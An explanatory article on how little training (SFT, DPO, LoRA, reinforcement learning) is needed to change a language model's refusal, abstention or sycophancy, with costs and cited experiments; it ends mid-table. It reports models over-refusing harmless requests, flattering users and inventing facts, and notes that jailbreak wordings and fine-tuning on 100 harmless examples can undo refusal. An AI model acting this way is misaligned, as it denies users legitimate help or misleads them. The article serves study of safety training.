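# How Cheaply a Narrow Safety Property Can Be Trained Into a Language Model

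## What it means to train one safety behaviour into a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often want to change one measurable safety behaviour, called a narrow safety property, and leave the rest alone. For example, they may want the model to refuse harmful requests, admit ignorance instead of inventing facts, or stop giving in to users who are wrong. This often takes very little training. A few hundred to a few thousand examples can change the measured behaviour substantially, and in some reported cases a single example has done so. Such brief training works most dependably for behaviour that the model can already produce. It often introduces an opposite fault, such as refusing harmless requests, and a similarly small amount of later training can undo the change.

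### From pretraining to one changed behaviour

Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using far less computation but a good deal of human labour. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures from the GPT-3 generation as 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for pretraining, 4.9 for teaching the model by example, and 60 for reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

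A fault in one behaviour may only be discovered after all this, perhaps when someone who downloaded the finished model is using it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA to follow ordinary instructions, then read its replies to 50 malicious ones and found that 44 were unsafe. To fix such a fault, a developer would use fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, rather than repeat pretraining.

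Each training example starts with a prompt, the text a user gives the model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each prompt comes with one good answer, which the model learns to imitate. Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of preference training that raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Models can produce these pairs without human writers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers sampled several answers to each prompt, had a second model score them, and kept the highest as chosen and the lowest as rejected. On safety prompts, where scores ran from 1 to 5, they used a pair only if the better answer scored above 3 and at least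 one point higher than the worse one.

Any of these methods can update all of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an alternative that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Bianchi and colleagues used LoRA to train models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on two graphics processors.

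A released assistant has usually been through more than one of these steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows the open model OLMo 2 7B through four published versions: the base model and those released after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer can start from any of these versions to change one behaviour, and the starting point affects how hard the change is to make.

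### Three behaviours and their opposite errors

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, asked a fine-tuned Llama model how to blow up a house, and it refused. It also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal. Safety on harmful requests is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts, often worded to get past refusal, that the model helps with. The Llama model complied with only 2% of the harmful prompts in two standard sets, but it also answered only about 40% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A model that refused everything would be useless but would have an attack success rate of zero.

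Testers therefore need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses the XSTest collection for this, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe ones. Trainers need harmless prompts too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes them into safety training so that the model does not end up refusing everything.

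Hallucination means stating something false or unsupported as if it were known. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. It would have been better for the model to abstain, which means saying that a question has no answer or that the model does not know it. In a summary of the same work, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI writes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

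A model can trivially avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I don't know". The opposite error is needless abstention, where a model declines a question it could have answered correctly. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models. A cautious one answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while a bolder one answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Across all questions, the cautious model hallucinates on 0.05% and answers 4.95% correctly, while the bolder one hallucinates on 8% and answers 72% correctly. These figures don't show which model can better tell what it doesn't know, since the bolder one might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. Zhang and colleagues therefore report coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that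 are wrong), and compare models at equal coverage. Plain accuracy can't replace these measures because it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues argue that this way of scoring is a main reason why hallucination survives post-training.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or good judgement. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares two conversations in which a model changes its answer after the user responds. In the first, the model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user doubts it without giving a reason. In the second, the model names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then switches to Max Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Bruch's concerto. Only the first change was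 sycophantic, because in the second the model was responding to new information.

Training a model simply to keep its answers would stop it from giving in to pressure, but also from responding to evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) calls the second error stubbornness, defined as keeping the original answer when the supplied context supports a different one. A model that never revised its answers would make this error despite having a sycophancy rate of zero. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares two Anthropic models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When a more credible source made the same suggestion, the rate rose by only 6 points for Opus 5, to 27%, and by 20 points for Sonnet 5, to 98%. Part of Opus 5's lower sycophancy rate is therefore reluctance to revise. Tests of this kind also leave out flattery,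 such as praise for a bad poem, which needs a separate measure.

### What "cheap" can mean

Studies use different measures of how little training a safety behaviour needs. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used a single prompt to train Qwen3 models to abstain from answering unanswerable questions. The prompt asks the price of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the opening rate. The model answers it many times, and training moves its word choices towards those of a frozen copy of itself that is instructed to abstain when a question is unanswerable. The method needs no correct answers or labels. Li and Gu also ran it on larger sets of problems.

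| Training run on Qwen3-4B | Distinct prompts | Sampled answers | Gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payphone question alone | 1 | 320 | 10 |
| Unanswerable problems only | 672 | 672 | 21 |
| Answerable and unanswerable problems | 1,120 | 1,120 | 35 |

A gradient update is one adjustment of the model's weights, here made after a batch of 32 answers. The largest run used 1,120 times as many distinct prompts as the payphone run, but only 3.5 times as many sampled answers and updates. Computing time, which developers usually count in GPU-hours, also depends on the size of the model and the length of its answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B wrote about 4,500 tokens on an average unanswerable test question, so 320 answers could run to more than a million tokens.

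Choosing prompts and testing the model also require generating answers. Li and Gu's procedure for ranking candidate prompts samples four answers to each of 679 problems, for a total of 2,716, more than eight times as many as the payphone run used. One pass through their test requires another 744.

The number of safety examples can understate how much training was involved. Bianchi and colleagues made LLaMA much safer with a few hundred safety examples, but they mixed these into 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained on the whole set four times, or roughly 600 updates at their batch size. Labelling the safety data took little work because the team drew the questions from an existing collection, had GPT-3.5 write the replies and checked the results by hand. By contrast, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial-scale effort in which developers built over 100,000 preference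 pairs to improve writing, instruction following and safety together, and annotated some of them manually.

### Installing, strengthening and restoring

A training run that works on one model may fail on another because the models differed before training. Installing a behaviour means producing it in a model that lacks it. Bianchi and colleagues did this for refusal with SFT on base models, as did Kim and Kim with 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones. Preference training can be poorly suited to this. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to install refusal by DPO in a small Brazilian Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metrics were almost perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. The report attributes this to a strong existing tendency to comply and a small dataset. Such a result can happen when a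 refusal becomes more probable than the rejected answer it is paired with, but some other compliant answer remains more probable than either.

Strengthening starts from a model that already shows the behaviour some of the time. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) applied DPO to three finished assistants that already refused many harmful requests. Average attack success under one well-known jailbreak, a wording designed to get past refusal, fell from 41% to 3%, while over-refusal rose from about 21% to 28%. Li and Gu's one-prompt result is also a case of strengthening. Their 4-billion-parameter model already abstained properly on 47% of unanswerable questions, and a two-sentence instruction in the prompt raised that to 75% without any training. The one-prompt result is therefore good evidence that one example can bring out an ability the model already has, but only weak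 evidence that it could create a new one.

A developer may also need to restore a behaviour that a model has lost, typically because someone fine-tuned it for another purpose. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning a model on 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 67%. One proposed explanation, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes to Jain and colleagues, is that safety training often puts a behavioural "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model. The amount of training needed to restore a behaviour therefore can't be inferred from the amount originally needed to instil it.

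### How precise a small test is

Many tests in this field are small. Three of the harmful-prompt sets that Bianchi and colleagues used have exactly 100 prompts each. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 prompts. The standard error of that rate is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100, or 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 16%. Halving the interval requires four times as many prompts. If two models each fail about 10% of the time on separate sets of 100, their scores have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

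Rates near one half are even less certain. Bianchi and colleagues measured over-refusal on 50 prompts, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of plus or minus 14 points. The formula fails for a perfect score because it gives an interval of zero width. By direct calculation, a model with no failures in 100 prompts could have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and the Portuguese model, which refused 0 of 16 prompts, could have a true refusal rate of up to about 17%.

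The opposite errors are often rare at first, so small increases are easy to miss. In Li and Gu's main run, needless abstention rose from zero to 3.2% of answerable questions. Their accuracy figures imply about 340 answerable questions, so the increase was 11 answers. With only 50 answerable questions, it would have been one or two answers.

These intervals account only for chance in which prompts were included in the test. They don't account for grading errors or for differences between the test prompts and those the model will receive in use. The grader is now often another language model. Kim and Kim checked the grader they used for harmful prompts against 120 examples.

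## How a preference update works and what it costs

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the training program computes the probability of each answer in a preference pair under both the model being trained and its frozen copy. It combines these four probabilities into a loss, a score that falls as the model shifts towards the chosen answer, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

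### The loss for one pair

The loss L for one pair is

L = −ln σ(β × m), where m = ln(p(c) / q(c)) − ln(p(r) / q(r))

- c and r are the chosen and rejected answers to the same prompt.
- p(c) is the probability that the model in training would write exactly c in reply to the prompt, and q(c) is the same probability under the frozen copy, or reference model. p(r) and q(r) are the equivalents for r.
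- ln is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- m is the margin. It measures how far training has moved the odds towards the chosen answer since the start.
- β is a positive constant that the developer sets. A larger β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin, which keeps the model closer to its frozen copy.

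The loss for a dataset is the average over its pairs.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived this formula from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus β times its distance from the frozen copy. The exact solution makes each answer's probability proportional to q × e^(reward/β). Solving for the reward gives β × ln(p/q) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a standard model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers c to r is σ(reward of c − reward of r). The prompt term cancels in the subtraction and leaves σ(β × m), so the developer can train on the pairs directly, without a reward model.

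Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem. Before training, the model assigns a log-probability of −40 to a flattering reply and −60 to a candid one. The developer marks the candid reply as chosen and sets β to 0.1.

| ln p(chosen) | ln p(rejected) | Margin m | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −55 | −45 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −50 | −50 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
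| −40 | −60 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

At the start the two copies are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the answers are. The last column is 1 − σ(β × m), which scales the pair's effect on the model's weights at the next update. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.119 when the margin reaches 20. Pairs the model has learned therefore contribute less, and later updates come mostly from pairs it still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

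The same mechanism gives labelling errors a disproportionate effect on training. If someone mistakenly marks the flattering reply as chosen while the other pairs teach the model candour, the margin on the mislabelled pair becomes negative. At a margin of −20, its weight is 0.881, over seven times that of a correctly labelled pair at +20. In a set of a few hundred pairs, a handful of such errors could make up much of the remaining training signal.

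A margin of 20 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 485 million, but the change to each token can be small. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the model reaches a margin of 20 by making each token of the chosen answer about 10% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 10% less probable.

The loss measures only how far the model has moved from the frozen copy, not which reply is now more probable. In the third row of the table, the loss has fallen by four fifths, but the candid reply is still only as probable as the flattering one. If the starting gap had been 40 instead of 20, the flattering reply would still be far more probable at the same loss. This may help explain how the Portuguese model combined near-perfect training metrics with no refusals.

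### What makes a pair informative

Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight. These two effects cancel exactly over any opening words the answers share. Later in the text they cancel only partly, but features common to both answers still tend to cancel, so the model mainly learns the differences. If every refusal in a dataset is short and every harmful answer is long, the model learns brevity along with refusal. Pairs that match in length, tone and topic, and differ only in the target behaviour, should give a cleaner signal.

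Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built pairs of this kind from a quiz collection. In each prompt, the user states a belief about a quiz answer and asks whether it is correct. When the belief is wrong, the chosen answer corrects it and the rejected one agrees. Other pairs use the same wording with a correct belief, and the chosen answer agrees. Without this second group, the model could reduce its loss by disagreeing with the user every time.

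Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applied the same principle to a model that calls software tools. When the needed tool was missing, the chosen answer said so and the rejected one invented the tool's output. Other examples made the tool available and favored an answer that used it over one that declined to use it. Even with both kinds of example, the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

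The two answers in a pair can also be too close for DPO to learn well from them. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split a public set of about 61,000 pairs, whose answers language models had rated, into three groups by the difference in rating. They then ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The closer the ratings, the worse the trained model did when a judge model compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. One suspected cause is that nearly identical answers produce unstable updates that make both answers less probable. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the other's.

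The close pairs were still useful. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the pairs with clearer differences, from easiest to hardest, and then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. The model's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO on Llama 3 8B. They measured closeness by rating, which is different from similarity in wording. "Yes, it's Sydney" and "No, it's Canberra" look alike but differ completely in accuracy. The two lines of reasoning are compatible if good pairs differ clearly in the behaviour the developer wants to change and match in everything else.

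### More pairs without more prompts

A developer can enlarge a dataset by attaching several rejected answers to each prompt, but this may add little. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, tested this by training GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen answer and the model's attempt was the rejected one. They scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of characters matched the original.

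| Preference pairs | Distinct prompts | Best score | Gain over SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 65 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 0 |

The largest set gave the worst results, and no amount of DPO on it improved on the starting model. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same 65 prompts and starting model. Feng and Yang attribute the failure to repeated training on a narrow set of prompts.

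This is weak evidence about safety training because the task was poetry, the model was tiny and the development set had only 12 poems. The gains are also no larger than the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.28. A larger experiment by Feng and Yang had a similar result, although it used SFT. They trained GPT-2 to tell whether two questions mean the same thing, in runs of about 14 minutes each. Two passes over 283,000 examples produced an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86.2, while ten passes over a tenth of the data produced 82.3. A claim that a safety behaviour needs "300 examples" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of distinct prompts.

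### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A developer who has preference pairs could instead discard the rejected answers and run SFT on the chosen ones. The loss is then −ln p(c). In the poem example, SFT would raise the log-probability of the candid reply from −60 but would not directly lower that of the flattering one. It would also teach the model everything about the chosen answer, including its length and phrasing, because there is no rejected answer to cancel out the features they share. But SFT directly raises the probability of the chosen answer until that answer is likely, which makes it a natural way to teach a model a behaviour it lacks.

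DPO often follows SFT. Rafailov and colleagues started DPO from a model already trained with SFT, and where no such model was available, they first trained one on the chosen answers. DPO may add little if the pairs only repeat what the model learned from SFT. On the question-matching task, Feng and Yang ran DPO after SFT, with the correct label as chosen and the wrong one as rejected. Accuracy rose from 89.87% to 90.05%, with one run of each.

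Reinforcement learning uses answers that the model writes during training. In one common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each prompt several times and a grader scores every answer. The program then subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model abstains in one of five answers to an unanswerable question and guesses in the other four, and the grader scores the abstention 1 and each guess 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the abstention gets +2 and each guess gets −0.5. Training then makes the abstention more probable and the guesses less probable.

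If the model guesses in all five answers, they all get a value of zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model producing the behaviour at least occasionally. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) ran SFT first for this reason in *Abstain-R1*, since their grader gave full marks only to answers that abstained and correctly explained what was missing. DPO can learn from a chosen answer that the model would almost never write, although a large initial gap may remain, as in the poem example. But reinforcement learning trains on the model's current mistakes, whereas a fixed set of pairs can go out of date as the model changes.

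### Training a small part of the model

A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes this matrix and adds the product of two smaller, trainable matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. The shared dimension, 16, is called the rank. The two smaller matrices have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights in total, so the developer trains 1/128 as many weights as in the full matrix.

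Developers often apply LoRA to only some of a model's matrices. Pandey applied it at rank 16 to two matrices in each layer. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, that means training about 6.8 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model.

LoRA mainly saves memory. The usual optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, stores two running averages for every weight it trains. At four bytes each, these averages take up 64 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, not counting the model itself. With LoRA, they take up well under one gigabyte. DPO with LoRA also doesn't need a second copy of the model, because switching off the added matrices restores the original. Pandey obtained the reference probabilities this way.

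LoRA saves much less computation, because every token still passes through all the frozen weights and training still has to trace errors back through them to reach the added matrices. Feng and Yang saw no noticeable reduction in training time on an Nvidia H100. On their question-matching task, LoRA with the best rank they tried reached 86.3% accuracy after three passes through the data, while training all the weights reached 89.2%. That gap may not carry over to larger models or to a narrow change in behaviour.

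### The computing bill for 1,000 pairs

The amount of computation can be roughly estimated from the number of tokens and the size of the model. Training on 1,000 pairs for three epochs, or passes through the data, with 400 tokens for each answer together with its prompt, involves 1,000 × 2 × 400 × 3 = 2.4 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out the corrections. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 1.15 × 10^17 operations. The frozen copy has to process the 800,000 distinct tokens once, at two operations per parameter per token, which adds 0.13 × 10^17, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^17.

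A modern data-centre GPU running efficiently can perform around 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the run would take a little over five minutes. Rental prices vary by provider and GPU type, but each dollar of hourly rent adds only about 9 cents to the cost of the run. The table below assumes $5 per GPU-hour.

| Training run | Model size | GPU time | Cost at $5 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate: DPO, 1,000 pairs, 3 epochs | 8 billion | 5 minutes | $0.44 |
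| Pandey: DPO, 1,000 pairs, 2 epochs | 2 and 7 billion | 30–60 minutes | $2.50–$5 |
| Liang and colleagues: reinforcement learning, 100 steps | 3 billion | about 20 hours | about $100 |

Pandey's runs, which reduced sycophancy in both models, took far longer than the rule of thumb predicts. With at most 256 tokens per answer, training the 7-billion-parameter model should have taken under three minutes at the same speed, but real runs rarely reach that speed. Pandey's program handled two pairs at a time, which can leave much of a GPU idle, recalculated intermediate results to save memory, and stopped to evaluate and save the model. The estimate is best treated as a lower limit, and a developer with an ordinary setup should expect training to take an hour or more. Even then, the training run itself costs only a few dollars.

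Liang and colleagues used four A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, for about five hours to improve abstention. If their batch size of 256 counts prompts, then with five answers per prompt the model generated 128,000 answers over 100 steps. Pandey's program processed 2,000 answers twice, or 4,000 in all. Liang's reinforcement learning run would then have handled 32 times as many answers, and it used 20 to 40 times as many GPU-hours. These ratios match partly by coincidence, because the hardware, models and answer lengths all differed, but the number of answers accounts for much of the gap in GPU-hours.

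### Costs outside the training run

These figures exclude the work of producing the data. Pandey's pairs took little work because a quiz collection supplied the questions and correct answers. Sampling can be more wasteful. To obtain 97 pairs, Feng and Yang generated ten continuations for each of 131 sonnets, or 1,310 in total, and discarded most of them. At that rate, 1,000 pairs would require about 13,500 answers. For the 8-billion-parameter example, generating those answers would take about two thirds as many operations as the training run, but probably more time than the run, because a model generates text one token at a time.

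A person or a model then has to judge the answers. If a person spent one minute on each pair, 1,000 pairs would take almost 17 hours, which would cost far more than the GPU. A model can judge them for less money, but its errors enter the training signal. Liang and colleagues compared the small model that graded their training run with OpenAI's stronger o4-mini on 174 explanations of why a mathematics problem had no answer. The small model erred mostly by rejecting good explanations. It rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted, and accepted only 2 that o4-mini rejected.

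Published training times also describe the settings that worked. Pandey chose 1,000 pairs because pilot runs showed this was the smallest number that measurably affected the 2-billion-parameter model. The final runs, including two controls, took about 3 of the study's few hundred GPU-hours, although much of the rest went on analysing the models' internals. Liang and colleagues ran their preliminary SFT for ten epochs and kept the model from the third. They also report at least five other versions of the reinforcement learning run, with different rewards or part of the training removed. If each took 20 GPU-hours, as the main run did, they add at least 100 GPU-hours to the total.

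Testing takes labour and computation. To measure whether models invent tools, Yin and colleagues began with 349 tools and had ChatGPT-4o write the questions. Two people reviewed every question, a third settled disagreements, and 296 tools remained. Liang and colleagues' main test has about 2,900 questions, so testing ten versions of a model on it takes about 29,000 answers, compared with the 2,000 in a training set of 1,000 pairs.

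By far the largest cost is pretraining, which the developer usually doesn't pay for. Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, almost four million times as many as the DPO run. A few dollars of preference training can change the model's behaviour only because pretraining has already given it the language and knowledge that the new behaviour draws on.

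## Refusing harmful requests: how the result changes with the number of examples

Computing time is so cheap that the number of examples a developer must collect matters more than the cost of training on them. For refusal, published figures range from a few hundred examples to tens of thousands.

### Early results with LLaMA

In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety demonstrations to their 20,000 ordinary instructions and compared the resulting models. A scoring model, trained on human ratings, graded the replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (strongly toxic). Harmfulness began to fall with 100 demonstrations and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The team put the amount needed at a few hundred demonstrations, or about 3% of the training mix. General ability barely changed. LLaMA 7B answered 77.2% of one set of yes/no questions correctly with no safety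 data and 77.1% with 2,000 demonstrations.

Bianchi and colleagues started with demonstrations that used questions, such as how to break into a house, and rewrote the questions as instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. The team tested only plain requests. They did not try prompts worded to get past refusal, and they expected skilled attackers to succeed with them.

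More demonstrations also made the models refuse more harmless requests. With 2,000 demonstrations, LLaMA 7B was overcautious on more than half of the 50 harmless test prompts. The team suspected that its training data had too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

Kim and Kim later used the same safety data to train newer base models. They varied the number of examples, from 256 to 2,048, and the content of the replies. One version contained only a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", and another only the reason, for example that counterfeiting money is illegal. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Its two harmful columns cover separate collections of plain requests.

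| Reply in training | Examples | Complied, harmful set 1 | Complied, harmful set 2 | Answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 256 | 3% | 2% | 46% |
| Bare refusal | 2,048 | 1% | 0% | 18% |
| Reason only | 256 | 2% | 6% | 65% |
| Reason only | 2,048 | 2% | 0% | 66% |

With 256 examples, the model already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so more examples could help only a little. Adding refusals without reasons mostly taught it to refuse harmless requests too, while adding refusals with reasons did not. This suggests that over-refusal depends heavily on the content of the examples as well as their number.

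The share of general data in the mix also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* raised the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 but kept the amount of general data fixed, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the share removed most of the increase, although these checks used only 34 harmless prompts.

### From 100 to 63,094 preference pairs

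Guan and colleagues tested a much wider range of dataset sizes. They applied DPO with LoRA to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant that already refused about 94% of plainly worded harmful requests. The preference pairs came from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a public collection built from answers by Llama-family models to 44,600 prompts. It labels 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

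Guan and colleagues drew pairs from an unfiltered version of this data, which had 63,094 pairs, and from a filtered subset of 5,406, in which every pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. They tested every trained model on about 313 harmful prompts, all reworded in the same way to get past refusal, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge the answers. Before training, the attack success rate was 34.9%.

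| Preference pairs | Approximate updates | Attack success, unfiltered | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–2 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 200 | 2 | 34.7% | 33.5% |
| 500 | 4 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 unfiltered, 5,406 filtered | 40 | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 78 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 156 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 313 | 12.2% | – |
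| 63,094 | 493 | 9.9% | – |

The update counts follow from the batch size of 256 and two passes through the data. The results for 100 and 200 pairs are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

A few hundred pairs were not enough to make the model reliably refuse harmful requests. With 100 filtered pairs, it helped with only about three fewer prompts than before training, and with 500 it still helped with more than a quarter of the prompts. Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 5,406 pairs. The final rate of 0.3% represents a single harmful answer, so the true rate could be nearly 2% by the usual confidence interval.

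Filtering the data helped far more than adding to it. The model did about as well with 2,000 filtered pairs as with 40,000 unfiltered ones. Training on the full set, which includes all 5,406 filtered pairs, left the attack success rate at 9.9%. The other 57,688 pairs therefore seem to have weakened the effect of the filtered ones, even though the model received almost twelve times as many updates. Similarly, the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.7% to 12.5% with the full set and to zero with the filtered pairs.

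Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found a likely reason. They used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from the same public collection, and it labelled the chosen answer unsafe in 82.2% of them. The chosen answer is the safer of the two, but it may still be harmful. For example, one user asks how to hide a licence plate to take free fuel. The chosen answer suggests putting the plate in the boot, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. DPO trains a model mainly on the differences between two answers, so a pair in which both go along with a harmful request teaches the model little about refusing it.

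### More examples or more training?

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their design is flawed because it fixed the number of passes, so larger datasets also gave the model more updates. The 100-pair run made one or two updates, compared with about 42 for the 5,406-pair run. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more distinct examples from the effect of longer training. A developer who repeated 100 good pairs for 40 updates might get much better results than those in the table, or might only teach the model to memorise the pairs.

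Results from Flow, another method in the same experiment, suggest that DPO left some of the information in the small datasets unused. Flow keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts its internal activations while it generates an answer. Guan and colleagues trained these adjustments for ten passes in much smaller batches. With 200 filtered pairs, Flow lowered the attack success rate to 27.4%, compared with 33.5% for DPO, which made only two updates. With 1,000 pairs, DPO had the lower rate. The two methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the extra updates.

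The flaw does not explain the advantage of filtered data, because the filtered and unfiltered runs had the same number of updates at each matched size. At 2,000 pairs, for example, both had about 16 updates, and the attack success rate was 12.8% with filtering and 26.3% without it.

### Checking the judge and the cost in over-refusal

These results depend on DeepSeek-V3.2 labelling the answers correctly. Guan and colleagues told it to count an answer as harmful only if it gave usable help with the request. Usable instructions counted as harmful even with a warning attached, but vague discussion of the topic did not. One of the researchers then read 624 answers without seeing the automatic labels and classified 258 as safe and 366 as harmful. DeepSeek-V3.2's labels matched the researcher's on 98.6% of them. It wrongly flagged six safe answers and missed three harmful ones. Labels produced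 with an older set of grading instructions had matched on only 90.5%.

All 624 answers in the check came from models before safety training, so it does not directly measure the judge's accuracy on the trained models. False alarms are unlikely to have distorted the best result. At the error rate found in the check, the judge would have flagged about seven of 312 safe answers by mistake, but it flagged only one answer in total. Plain refusals are probably easier to grade than the mixed answers of a model without safety training.

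Guan and colleagues measured over-refusal on harmless prompts from XSTest after training on the 5,406 filtered pairs.

| Model | Over-refusal before DPO | Over-refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The changes in the two larger models are each about five prompts out of 250, in opposite directions, so they could easily be chance. The increase in the smallest model is far too large to be chance. This model also reached an attack success rate of 0.3%, so part of its improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything that looks dangerous. Guan and colleagues did not report its over-refusal at each dataset size, so a developer can't tell from the experiment whether, say, 2,000 pairs would have offered a better compromise.

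### Larger datasets for models that read images

Another experiment shows over-refusal rising and then falling as the dataset grows. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models that accept images as well as text. Their dataset has 53,101 queries, 46% of them safe. It includes 10,115 pairs of queries in which the text is the same but the images differ, and only one query is safe. For example, a request for help planning an event may seem harmless unless the user attaches a picture of a riot.

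The training added a second loss to ordinary DPO. For a fixed answer, this loss raised the answer's probability with the image it suited relative to its probability with the other image. This directly trained the model to use the image when deciding whether to refuse.

| Preference examples | Harmless answers to unsafe queries | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.90% | 4.06% |
| 5,000 | 91.35% | 5.01% |
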